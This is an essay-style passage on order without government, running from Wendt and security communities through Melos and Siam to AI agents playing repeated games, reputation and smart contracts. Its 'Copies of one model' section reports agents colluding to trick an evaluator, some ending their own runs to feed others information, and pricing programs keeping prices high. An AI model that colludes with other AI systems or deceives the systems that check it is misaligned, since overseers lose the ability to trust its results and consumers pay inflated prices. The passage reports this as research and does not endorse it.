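Wendt's main evidence for a Lockean culture is that recognised states seldom die. He cites David Strang's finding that, since 1415, states that European governments recognised as sovereign have survived at a much higher rate than states they did not recognise. The Aztec and Inca empires were much stronger, relative to their neighbours, than Monaco or Singapore is today, but Spain destroyed both empires, while the microstates are flourishing. Some governments that barely control their own territory also survive, because other states still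 treat them as sovereign.

Strang's comparison does not prove that recognition protected any state. European governments may have been more willing to recognise states that were difficult to conquer, in which case strength would explain both the recognition and the survival. Strength cannot explain every case, because Monaco would be easy to conquer. But recognition has failed to protect states when a strong neighbour was determined enough. Poland's neighbours recognised it before they divided it, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were members of the League of Nations when the Soviet Union annexed them in 1940. Many governments refused to accept that annexation, which helped the three countries restore their independence in 1991.

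### Security communities

Wendt relies on the work of the political scientist Karl Deutsch for his account of friendship. In 1957 Deutsch and his colleagues described a *security community*, a group whose members have real assurance that they will settle their disputes without fighting. An *amalgamated* community has a common government, while a *pluralistic* one consists of separate states. Deutsch and his colleagues found that pluralistic communities had the better record of keeping the peace, which is evidence against the view that peace needs a ruler.

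The Nordic countries, for example, had real disputes over land but stopped regarding war as a way to settle them. When Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, both sides mobilised troops, but they negotiated a settlement and dismantled fortifications along the border. In 1921 Sweden accepted a ruling by the League of Nations that the Åland Islands, whose people spoke Swedish and wanted to join Sweden, belonged to Finland. Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931 and gave it up two years later, when an international court decided in Denmark's favour.

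The Nordic countries were much slower to adopt the rule of mutual aid. Sweden sent Finland weapons and volunteers when the Soviet Union attacked it in 1939, but did not enter the war, and it stayed neutral when Germany invaded Denmark and Norway the next year. All five countries have belonged to the same alliance only since 2024, when Sweden joined NATO. Wendt says that the two rules of friendship tend to go together in practice. In the Nordic case, the second took most of a century to follow the first, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a major reason it did.

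### Can a state know who its friends are?

Dale Copeland, whose criticism of the English School also concerned uncertainty, makes a similar objection to Wendt in an essay reprinted in Guzzini and Leander's *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005). A state that means harm has good reason to appear friendly. Wendt's three degrees make the problem worse, because a state that keeps the peace out of fear or self-interest looks much like one that believes in it. Wendt also mostly sets aside domestic politics, but Copeland points out that upheaval at home can turn even a sincerely peaceful neighbour into an aggressor, whatever gestures it has exchanged with other states.

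In his 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt accepts all five of Mearsheimer's realist assumptions, including that no state can be completely sure of another's intentions. But he argues that nobody is completely sure of anything, and that what matters is whether the doubt is large enough to justify assuming the worst. He thinks it would be crazy for Norway and Sweden to treat each other as enemies.

He is right about that, but, as in the stag hunt, how much doubt a state can accept depends on what it could lose. Suppose that arming against a neighbour costs 1 unit a year, and that an unarmed country would lose 200 units if the neighbour attacked. If arming would prevent that loss, it is worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of attack is above 0.5 per cent. The chance that Sweden will attack Norway is surely far below that. Finland was never so sure of Russia, and it kept conscription after the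 Cold War. Sweden suspended conscription in 2010 and decided in 2017 to bring it back.

Copeland's worry that states' intentions may change, like Mearsheimer's, is harder to answer. Germany accepted its western borders in 1925 and joined the League the next year, but by 1933 Hitler was in power. France had good reason to keep some protection against such a change, but that does not mean every state should expect the same of every other.

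### Do groups need outsiders?

Jonathan Mercer's objection comes from psychology. In experiments around 1970, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided English schoolboys into groups, supposedly by which of two painters they preferred. The boys had nothing to quarrel about and could not win anything for themselves, but when they shared out money they favoured their own group. Many accepted less money for their group in order to put it further ahead of the other. Mercer argued in 1995 that states, being groups, will likewise tend to put themselves first and compete, even if nobody has threatened them.

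Wendt accepts that groups favour themselves, but replies that this need not make them enemies. Norwegians can want to beat Sweden at skiing without wanting to invade it. People can also belong to several groups, so someone may identify with Texas, the United States and the West. These replies show that friendship between states is possible, but Mercer's point still weakens the story of the first meeting, in which the parties start out neutral. If he is right, each party starts with a bias towards itself, and rivalry will usually come more easily than friendship.

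### What moves states from one culture to another?

Wendt names four causes that lead one culture to give way to another: states depend on one another, they face a common fate, they become more alike, and they restrain themselves. He gives self-restraint a special place because a state will not identify with others if it fears that they will swallow it up. This explanation is incomplete, because self-restraint is a large part of what distinguishes rivals from enemies. Saying that it turns enemies into rivals therefore comes close to restating the difference between them.

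The political scientist Davide Fiammenghi complains that, read broadly, the slogan about anarchy is trivially true. Waltz also knew that states' identities change. The slogan adds something new only if it helps us predict which changes will occur. Wendt predicts that a system may stay where it is or move from enmity towards friendship, but will not slide back without a large outside shock. He compares states to voters, who fight hard to keep the vote once they have it.

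Ancient China seems to have moved the other way. In 638 BC the duke of Song reportedly lost a battle after refusing, as a matter of honour, to attack an enemy army while it was crossing a river. By 260 BC Qin, which went on to conquer all its rivals, was killing prisoners on an enormous scale. Wendt could call the new mass armies an outside shock. But he also counts revolutions inside states as outside shocks, and it is hard to think of a slide that so broad a definition could not explain.

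### Does anarchy end in a world state?

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) went much further, arguing that every kind of anarchy is unstable and that the world will end up with a single state holding a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guessed that this would take 100 to 200 years.

Part of Wendt's argument is that states that fear one another keep improving their weapons, so war becomes more destructive and even large states become easy to destroy. He does not think this is enough to produce a world state. Nuclear powers may prefer to keep deterring one another, and governments may distrust one another too much to create a common power even if all would gain from it.

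He therefore adds the German philosopher Hegel's idea that people and groups want others to recognise them as having rights and standing of their own, and will sometimes die for that recognition. A conqueror cannot settle the matter by force, because his subjects will eventually resist and he gets little satisfaction from being honoured by people he considers worthless.

Wendt derives five stages from these two pressures. States begin as enemies. In the second stage they recognise one another's sovereignty, but people still die in their wars over territory. In the third they give up war, but if one of them attacks another, the rest don't have to help the victim. In the fourth they promise to defend one another, but each can still withdraw its promise and rearm, so recognition still depends on the others' goodwill. The fifth stage is a world state, which alone can make recognition an enforceable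 right. Such a state could leave national armies and local politics in place, and might look like a completed European Union extended to the whole world. Wendt arrives at much the same conclusion as the domestic analogy, though he had done as much as anyone to show that states can be friends without a ruler.

Wendt answers the old fear that a world state would be a tyranny by arguing that a tyranny would deny people recognition and so would not last. He adds that anarchy is already rather like despotism, since a sovereign state can kill foreigners without answering to them. The second point is strong, but the first gives little comfort to people who would have to live under the tyranny until it ended.

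Few scholars have followed Wendt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* calls him somewhat of an outlier and finds that practically nobody in these debates supports a coercive, centralised world government. Vaughn Shannon's *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005) objects that the argument both neglects human choice and relies on it. If states make anarchy what it is, they can also choose not to replace it. Wendt holds that choices affect how and when a world state forms, but not whether it does, and that progress will eventually outweigh any setback. He also counts the break-up of the colonial empires into many new states as progress towards a single one, because peoples must win recognition before they will agree to merge. Because the theory has no deadline and both mergers and break-ups count in its favour, it is nearly impossible to refute.

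Wendt's argument also has difficulty with the great powers. He admits that they have the least to gain from a world state, but expects the threat from small states and armed groups with deadlier weapons to change their minds. Frightened great powers might equally try to stop others from getting those weapons. It is also unclear whether recognition requires a common enforcer. Norway and Sweden shared a king until 1905, and they have recognised each other's independence for more than a century without a common enforcer.

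## Equal and unequal vulnerability

Norway and Sweden are fairly close in strength, which may make it easier for them to respect each other. Most pairs of states are much less equal, and writers on order without government seem to contradict one another about whether inequality helps maintain order.

Bull thought that unequal vulnerability makes anarchy more tolerable among states than among individuals. He held that Hobbes's state of nature is intolerable because everyone is equally vulnerable to everyone else. States are unequally vulnerable. Luxembourg cannot destroy France, and great powers have had much less to fear from small states than from one another. Waltz also saw stability in inequality. He argued that very strong states have a large stake in how the whole system runs and enough power to influence it, so inequality makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

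Hume and Hart support the opposite conclusion. Hume imagines a rational species living among human beings, but so weak in body and mind that it could never make them feel the effects of its resentment. He thinks humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. The creatures would keep their possessions only with people's permission. For Hume, justice exists because it is useful, and he thinks ignoring it here would inconvenience nobody.

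In *Laws and Morals*, Hart considered what would happen if some people were immensely stronger than others or needed much less rest. Such people might gain a lot from aggression and little from compromise. Penalties would not work if the lawbreakers were stronger than everyone who supported the law, so the weak would have to accept some strong man's "protection" on the best terms they could get. Hart thought that differences in strength among states had similarly made organised sanctions impossible for centuries and limited international law to matters that states did not consider vital.

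Since Hart wrote this in 1961, the UN Security Council has used its enforcement powers several times, most notably in the First Gulf War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law*. The war fits his reasoning quite well, because Iraq was much weaker than the coalition against it and no permanent member used its veto to protect Iraq.

### How easily, and how evenly

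Fear makes life miserable, but it also gives people an incentive to come to terms with their neighbours. A state too strong to be afraid escapes the misery but loses that incentive. Part of the contradiction disappears because Bull was mainly concerned with the misery, while Hume and Hart were concerned with the incentive.

Bull's comparison also changes two things at once. Hobbes's persons are all easy to kill, and about equally so. States are hard to destroy, for the reasons Spinoza and Clausewitz gave, and some are much harder to destroy than others. Either difference might make anarchy more bearable among states than among persons.

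If ten states can each destroy any of the others, each has nine states to fear. If only two of them can destroy others, each of these great powers has one state to fear, and each of the eight small states has two. Even the weak are then threatened by fewer states, which supports Bull. But if none of the ten could destroy another, they would be equal and would have nobody to fear. The improvement comes from having fewer states that can destroy others, and inequality is only one way to achieve that. Its drawback is that the small states cannot threaten the great powers in return.

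Waltz saw stability in inequality, but in 1981 he also argued that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world more peaceful, even though a small state with nuclear weapons becomes much more nearly equal to a large one. Both arguments are about making war less attractive. He thought that a few great powers can manage their relations more easily than many can, and that a state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons is a very poor target. Hart thought international law might become more like domestic criminal law if everyone had atomic weapons, but he left the question open.

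### The repeated game between unequals

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player facing permanent retaliation has reason to keep cooperating only if the weight it gives the next round's payoff, relative to the current one, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from cheating, R from cooperation and P from conflict. Unequal players have different payoffs, so each has its own threshold, and cooperation lasts only if both players meet theirs.

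Suppose the weaker side always has the usual payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, which give a threshold of 0.5. The stronger side's threshold depends on its situation:

| The stronger side's situation | T | R | P | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict costs it as much as it costs the weaker side | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| It loses little from conflict | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| It loses nothing from conflict | 5 | 3 | 3 | None below 1 |
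| It loses little from conflict, but the weaker side is hard to conquer | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

When P is 2.5, a government that sees a 20 per cent chance each year that the relationship will end has barely enough reason to hold back. When P is 3, as in Hume's case, no expected future gives it enough reason, because the conflict meant to punish it leaves it as well off as peace. Making the weaker side more afraid does not help. If its own P fell from 1 to 0, its threshold would drop to 0.4, but it was already willing to keep the peace.

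In the last row, the stronger side still has little to fear from conflict, yet its threshold is the same as between equals. It gains so little by attacking that even a small penalty deters it. Unequal states can therefore live in peace if the weak ones are hard to conquer, which is roughly the situation Bull described.

A weak state may also secure restraint by giving the stronger side part of its gains from peace. Suppose it gives 0.5 in every peaceful round, so that peace brings the stronger side 3.5 and the weaker side 2.5. If the stronger side's P is 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, its threshold is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the weaker side's is 2.5/4, or about 0.63. This unequal bargain can last even though an equal one could not. Hart's weak people make this kind of bargain when they submit on the best terms they can get.

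These payoffs are invented, and in practice they tend to change together. Mountains and a good army make a country harder to conquer and also increase the attacker's losses. The model also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate, and it leaves out other states and any scruples the stronger side may have.

### An experiment with unequal partners

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out a general version of this problem in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019) and tested it on people. In each round of their game, every player receives an endowment and decides how much to contribute to a common pool. The game multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity and divides the total equally among everyone. With two players and a productivity of 1.6, someone who contributes a token gets 0.8 back and gives the partner 0.8. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the token, but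 both earn more if both contribute than if neither does.

A player who withholds everything gains 0.2 for each token of their own endowment. If the partner then stops contributing for good, the player loses 0.8 in every later round for each token of the partner's endowment. The threshold is therefore the player's endowment divided by four times the partner's. It is 0.25 between equals and 0.75 for someone three times as rich as the partner. Someone more than four times as rich has no self-interested reason to cooperate, however long the game lasts. Hauser and colleagues prove that in any game of this general kind, full cooperation becomes impossible once one player has too large a share of the total endowment.

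But inequality can help when the players also differ in productivity. A less productive player gets less back from each token contributed, and so is more tempted to keep it. Giving that player a smaller endowment reduces what they can gain by withholding and leaves the partner more to retaliate with.

Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and put them in pairs, and 203 pairs finished the experiment. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, and from then on each round had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. The thresholds below come from applying the condition for cooperation to each player and taking the higher figure.

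| Treatment | Endowments | Productivity | Threshold | Share of endowment contributed | Gain over endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| One player richer | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| One player more productive | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Richer player more productive | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
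| Richer player less productive | 75, 25 | 1.3, 1.9 | None below 1 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

The results fit the theory well. People contributed nearly three-quarters of their endowments in the three treatments with low thresholds, and less than half in the other two. When the richer player was less productive, they contributed only 39.7 per cent of their endowment, while the poorer player contributed 62.9 per cent. In about one round in eight, both gave exactly 25 tokens. This was all of the poorer player's endowment and a third of the richer player's, and the richer player may well have thought it fair.

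The experiment gives some support to Waltz's claim that inequality can be good for order, but only where the stronger party also contributes more to the common good. It is weaker evidence about vulnerability, because although the players had unequal incomes, nobody could seize a partner's tokens or throw the partner out of the game. Even the poorest player could retaliate by contributing nothing.

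### Athens and Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. The historian Thucydides reports a debate between the Athenian envoys and the island's leaders. He was in exile at the time, so the words are at least partly his own.

The Athenians refused to discuss justice. They said it applied only between parties with equal power to compel each other, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Hume says something similar about his imaginary creatures, but he thinks humanity would still require us to treat them gently. The Athenians instead offered to let Melos keep its land if it joined their alliance and paid tribute.

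The Melians replied that Athens too had an interest in fair treatment for anyone in danger, because its own fall would bring terrible revenge. They also warned that an attack would frighten other neutral states into joining Athens's enemies, and they hoped that Sparta, their mother city, would rescue them. The Athenians answered that they feared their own subjects more than Sparta, and that leaving a small island independent would make those subjects think Athens was weak.

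In terms of the repeated game, Athens had little to lose from the war, so its P was high. It also thought that peace with an independent Melos would damage its authority, which lowered its R. If R is no higher than P, the prospect of future dealings gives the stronger side no reason to hold back. Melos could have changed this by paying tribute or finding an ally strong enough to inflict heavy losses on the attackers. It refused to pay, and Sparta did not send help. The Melians surrendered after a siege of some months. The Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and later settled the island with their own people.

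The Melians' warning about revenge nearly came true. When Athens lost its fleet in 405 BC, its people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos, according to the historian Xenophon. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused, citing the city's past services to Greece. Sparta may also have wanted a counterweight to its own allies. Such a reversal was possible in 416 BC, but it seemed too remote to restrain the Athenians.

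### Small states between strong ones

The weak can sometimes divide the strong. Hume thought that men acting together had enough bodily force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women were commonly able to "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. Small states have often survived in a similar way, because one strong state prevented another from taking them.

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up most of what is now Laos. But Britain did not want France on the border of its colonies. In 1896 each country promised not to send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. Siam kept its independence, though it lost more territory to both of them over the next thirteen years. In the model, Britain had lowered France's T, because conquering central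 Siam would also have meant a quarrel with Britain.

Such protection is unreliable. In *State Death* (2007), a study of the deaths of states since 1816, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states between two rivals were especially likely to disappear. Each rival may fear that the other will take the country first, and neither can be sure that the other will keep a promise to leave it alone. Siam was therefore lucky to survive. Fazal also found that conquest rarely ended a state's existence after 1945, which she attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. A small state may be safer under such a norm than between two rivals, but only while some powerful state is willing to uphold the norm.

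A weak state's own resistance can also help protect it. The Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939 and lost more than 120,000 soldiers dead or missing in three and a half months. It then made peace, taking about a tenth of Finland's territory but leaving the country independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let Soviet troops in without a fight in autumn 1939 and lost their independence the next year. Resistance would not necessarily have saved them, since Finland had a larger population and more room to retreat, and the Soviet government worried that Britain and France might intervene. Still, Finland probably got better terms because its army, though unable to win the war, inflicted heavy losses.

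### Orderly for whom?

Bull's argument mainly shows that inequality makes anarchy more bearable for strong states. France, for example, need not worry about Luxembourg. But the people of Melos were worse off than the weakest person in Hobbes's state of nature, who could at least have killed the strongest person while he slept.

Hart argues that even a society with a government can last while protecting only some of its members, as ancient Athens did with its slaves. *Laws and Morals* adds that a government can make this worse. It needs the willing support of only some people to run its courts and police, which it can then use to hold down the rest. A common ruler is therefore not a sure remedy for unequal vulnerability, since the ruler may be the strong party from whom the weak need protection.

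An unequal order may still be better for the weak than the available alternatives. Siam lost a good deal of territory, but its people might have lost more in a war between Britain and France. A small state may reasonably prefer one demanding protector to five hostile neighbours. The test is whether the weaker party is safer and more secure in its possessions than it would otherwise be. Neither the stronger party's word nor the fact that the weaker party has stopped fighting proves this.

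### Parties that cannot resist at all

Every weaker party in this evidence had some means of resistance. The poorer players in the experiment could withhold their tokens, and Siam could turn to Britain. Even the Melians twice broke through part of the Athenian siege lines, and had survived an Athenian attack ten years earlier.

For parties that really cannot resist, Hume relies on humanity. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that this is not enough, because humanity "feels extensive, but acts narrow". People may pity anyone whose suffering they see, but they mostly help those close to them. Hume himself writes that Europeans' superiority over the American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that the Indians were in the position of his powerless creatures, and that Europeans then threw off humanity as well as justice. The Indians could in fact resist,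 but the belief that they were powerless was enough to make compassion fail.

Scholars disagree about who else the passage covers. Zagorac reports that Martha Nussbaum thinks Hume's criteria exclude people with disabilities from justice, while Simon Hope replies that Hume meant a difference between species, larger than any between human beings. Brian Barry pointed out that human beings could become the weaker species if they met one with much more advanced technology.

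Hume was too quick to conclude that parties without power can have no rights. A newborn baby cannot make anyone feel its resentment, yet nearly every country treats killing one as a serious crime. Other adults, who can resist, enforce the baby's rights. A powerless party can therefore be protected if enough powerful ones care about it and are willing to restrain the rest. Animals, Hume's clearest example, have far fewer such defenders. Many countries have laws against cruelty to them, but people still kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

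## AI agents dealing with one another

Companies and individuals have begun to let AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for them. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. When two companies' agents meet, neither has to obey the other. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) points out that the usual software for managing groups of agents is little help, because it assumes that one organisation owns all of them and can write their rules.

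Anarchy among AI agents is only partial, because they act for owners, most of whom live under a government. If a purchasing agent orders goods and its owner refuses to pay, the seller can sue the owner. Agents here are more like merchants' clerks than sovereign states. But the owner may be hidden or abroad, and the law struggles to divide responsibility between an agent's developer and the company that deployed it (Osmond 2026, *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*). Agents can also make thousands of deals before a court hears one case, so it matters how much order they can keep among themselves.

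### Language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven tournaments, most of them against classic strategies such as tit for tat. They used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and told each model the chance that a match would end after each round. High-scoring strategies gained copies in the next phase, and low-scoring ones lost them.

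When the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85 per cent of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 88 per cent. A 75 per cent chance of ending gives a discount factor of 0.25, which is too low for cooperation to score better than defection, even against grim trigger. Under that condition, Gemini's cooperation fell to 2 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 96 per cent, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each set of conditions only once, so luck may have affected which strategies survived, but it can hardly explain so large a difference in behaviour.

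Those models are old, and their successors behave differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas that the models knew would last ten rounds. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This ranking is rough because the nine strongest models played only against fixed programs, while the rest also played one another. Changes across each company's smaller models are better evidence. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano) at OpenAI, and rose from 8 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 57 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) at Google.

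Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in earlier rounds but never in the last, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but concedes that it may just not reason backwards from the end. Hobbes's Fool would recommend Gemini's strategy, and an agent that follows it is a safe partner only while the other side can still retaliate.

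*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also found a bias towards cooperation, in 10 of 12 combinations of recent models and prompts. But according to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), the chance that a game will continue hardly affects how much models cooperate, though it strongly affects how much people do. Much of the models' cooperation may therefore be a habit from training, which the next round of training could remove.

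### What helps selfish agents cooperate

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models played a game only once, the five newer ones nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that, in theory, let selfish players cooperate. In the table, 0 means agents did as well as if everyone had defected, and 100 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

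| Arrangement | How it works | Original mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7 | 2 |
| Detailed reputation | Partners change, and agents see a partner's record and its earlier partners' records | 23 | – |
| Simple reputation | Partners change, and agents see only a partner's own record | 32 | – |
| Repetition | The same agents keep meeting, with an 80 per cent chance of another round | 59 | 99 |
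| Mediator | Agents may let a neutral program move for them | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80 | 100 |

The last column shows the calculated effect of users repeatedly switching to the models that scored best. This would remove most of the cheating under repetition, mediators or contracts, but would remove the little cooperation there was without any such arrangement. Repetition is the most encouraging case for order without a ruler, because it requires only that the same partners keep meeting.

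Reputation did much worse, though agents in a large market will often have to rely on it. Extra information about a partner's past seemed to confuse the models. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) reports that current models tend to be too forgiving in judging others' reputations, which lets cheats prosper in the long run. Gossip may help. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents sent one another messages about how others had behaved. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that this could sustain cooperation when each agent read the messages before acting.

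### Punishment in groups

People often keep order in groups by punishing those who do not contribute. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, looked for this behaviour in groups of agents built from small models that anyone can download. Each of four agents received 20 points a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave every member 0.4 points. In some runs, an agent could then spend 1 point to take 3 from another.

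In human experiments, the option to punish other members raises contributions. Bin Tareaf could compare contributions with and without this option for nine models, and in four of them the option lowered contributions by the final round. Contributions fell most among the models that spent most on punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests a reason. In its simulations, smaller models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, tended to punish the members who had contributed most, while a larger model, with 32 billion, punished those who had contributed least.

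Agents may therefore punish more sensibly as they become more capable, and these results are weak evidence about the strongest models, which are far larger than those tested. But they show that giving agents the power to punish is not enough to produce a useful norm. Small details can also affect cooperation. When Bin Tareaf listed the two moves of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, one model's cooperation fell by 58 percentage points.

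### Identity

Reputation restrains an agent only if others can recognise it. A state cannot abandon its territory and debts and return as a different state, but an owner can delete an AI agent and start a copy under a new name within minutes. If the owner does this after every deal, the copies can keep cheating unpunished, however much weight they give to future gains.

Charging for new names can restore the penalty for cheating. Suppose the fee is *F* points. With the usual payoffs, an agent that cheats once gains 2 points now and loses *F* in the next round, so cheating is not worthwhile if the discount factor times *F* is at least 2. With a discount factor of 0.8, the fee has to be at least 2.5 points. Honest newcomers also have to pay it, which is a drawback.

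In the reputation games of Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. This may be partly because partners without records appeared at the start, before any cheating could discourage cooperation. But if agents in a real market behaved this way, an agent would benefit more from a new identity than from a good reputation.

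Ruan and Zhang propose a registrar that ties every agent to a human owner, who bears the penalties for what it does. Renaming the agent would then not avoid the penalties unless the owner could also hide. This would probably work better than asking agents to recognise one another, but it relies on governments to identify people and hold them to account.

An agent can also keep its name while its behaviour changes. Affonso notes that a company might choose GPT-4o Mini as its purchasing agent because it cooperates, and then upgrade to GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated only 6 per cent of the time. States pose a similar problem when their governments change, though other states usually learn of the change.

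### Reading each other's code

AI agents may be able to bind themselves in ways that governments cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise, so two copies cooperate even if they meet only once. Neither player has a reason to switch to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect and the player who switched would get at most 1 point instead of 3.

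This program does not recognize an equally cooperative partner whose code differs from its own by even one word. A more flexible program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Although each program's cooperation then depends on the other's, two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts this theory into a form that a computer can check. It also studies programs that have only partial information about each other, and finds that the more they have, the more cooperation they can sustain.

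Early attempts to use the idea went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament of code-reading programs in which the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave them 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the names in the code were scrambled. That is impressive, but an error rate of about one in eight is too high if a mistake could be fatal.

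Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs and revise them after reading their opponents' code. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to use it, and others only to maximise their score. They calculated which types would spread in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the population could settle on either the honest agents or the deceptive ones, so letting agents read each other's code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

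Glass replaced the programs with nine strategies in ordinary English. One player decided whether to share a sum or keep it all, after seeing how the other would behave in the same position. The strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return came first, and always keeping everything came last. Reciprocating required little sacrifice in this game, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. Players also could not announce one strategy and follow another, because Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of strategies and applied them as written.

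A real AI agent can show its partner one program and run a different one, unless a third party can verify what is running. Even then, a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read a short program.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

A smart contract is a program on a ledger shared by many computers. It can hold the parties' money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose both agents accept a contract that transfers 2 points from a lone defector to the other player. A lone defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

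The payment serves the same purpose as a fine imposed by a Hobbesian sovereign, but the agents choose it themselves and it applies only to this one deal. In the experiment, the models proposed the contracts and voted on them, and one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. States have occasionally come close to such an arrangement. Under the agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis, the United States moved almost $8 billion of Iranian money into an account at the Bank of England, to be released once the hostages had left Iran. But both governments had to trust the bank and the Algerian intermediaries.

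The experiment's software enforced every contract perfectly, which makes the method look more effective than it would be in practice. A real smart contract can act only on what it can check, such as whether a payment has arrived, and it cannot check whether a consultant's advice was careless. Agents would still need reputation, or their owners' courts, for much of what they trade.

### Copies of one model

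Many agents run on the same few models, which makes it easier for them to agree. Bin Tareaf put 24 copies of a model in a group, paired them at random, and had each propose one of ten names. For ten of the twelve models tested, the group settled on a single name, largely because the copies already tended to propose the same names. When each agent saw the list in a different order, groups still settled reliably for seven of eight models, but the agents took longer and had to adjust to one another more.

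Agents can easily agree on a name because none of them gains by choosing a different one from the rest. In a prisoner's dilemma, similarity helps only if an agent recognises its copy and expects it to make the same choice. Tewolde and colleagues included pairs of the same model in their games played once, and the newer models almost always defected in those pairs too.

When copies do cooperate, they may harm outsiders. Sellers' agents that trust one another can keep prices high, and Affonso cites earlier work in which simple pricing programs learned to do this without being instructed to. Duclaux and colleagues worry about safety methods in which one AI system checks another, since the two might agree to overlook each other's faults. They cite reports of agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for the others. Openness about code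 could make such collusion easier, because it helps agents trust one another whatever they are cooperating on.

### Designed rules or spontaneous order?

Some researchers would rather design rules for agents than wait for order to emerge. In Ruan and Zhang's system, agents debate and vote on rules for their work and write them as smart contracts. Ordinary software carries out the contracts, and people judge disputes and penalise owners. People also write a set of basic rules that no agent can change. Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable, the group will behave acceptably. This is too hopeful as a general claim, because reasonable owners can still want their agents to fix prices.

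Osmond describes Institutional AI, a stricter proposal by Pierucci and colleagues. A public set of rules lists what each agent may do and how its permissions change if it misbehaves. Monitors look for violations, and the penalty must exceed the most any agent could gain by cheating. With the usual payoffs, the penalty must exceed 2 points if monitors catch every violation, and 8 points if they catch only one in four.

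Osmond also argues that this is easier than checking every agent's relations with every other. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, whereas regulators can check one set of rules once and then watch the thousand agents. This saves much more work in detecting cheating by a single agent than in detecting collusion, which regulators may be able to find only by comparing what several agents do.

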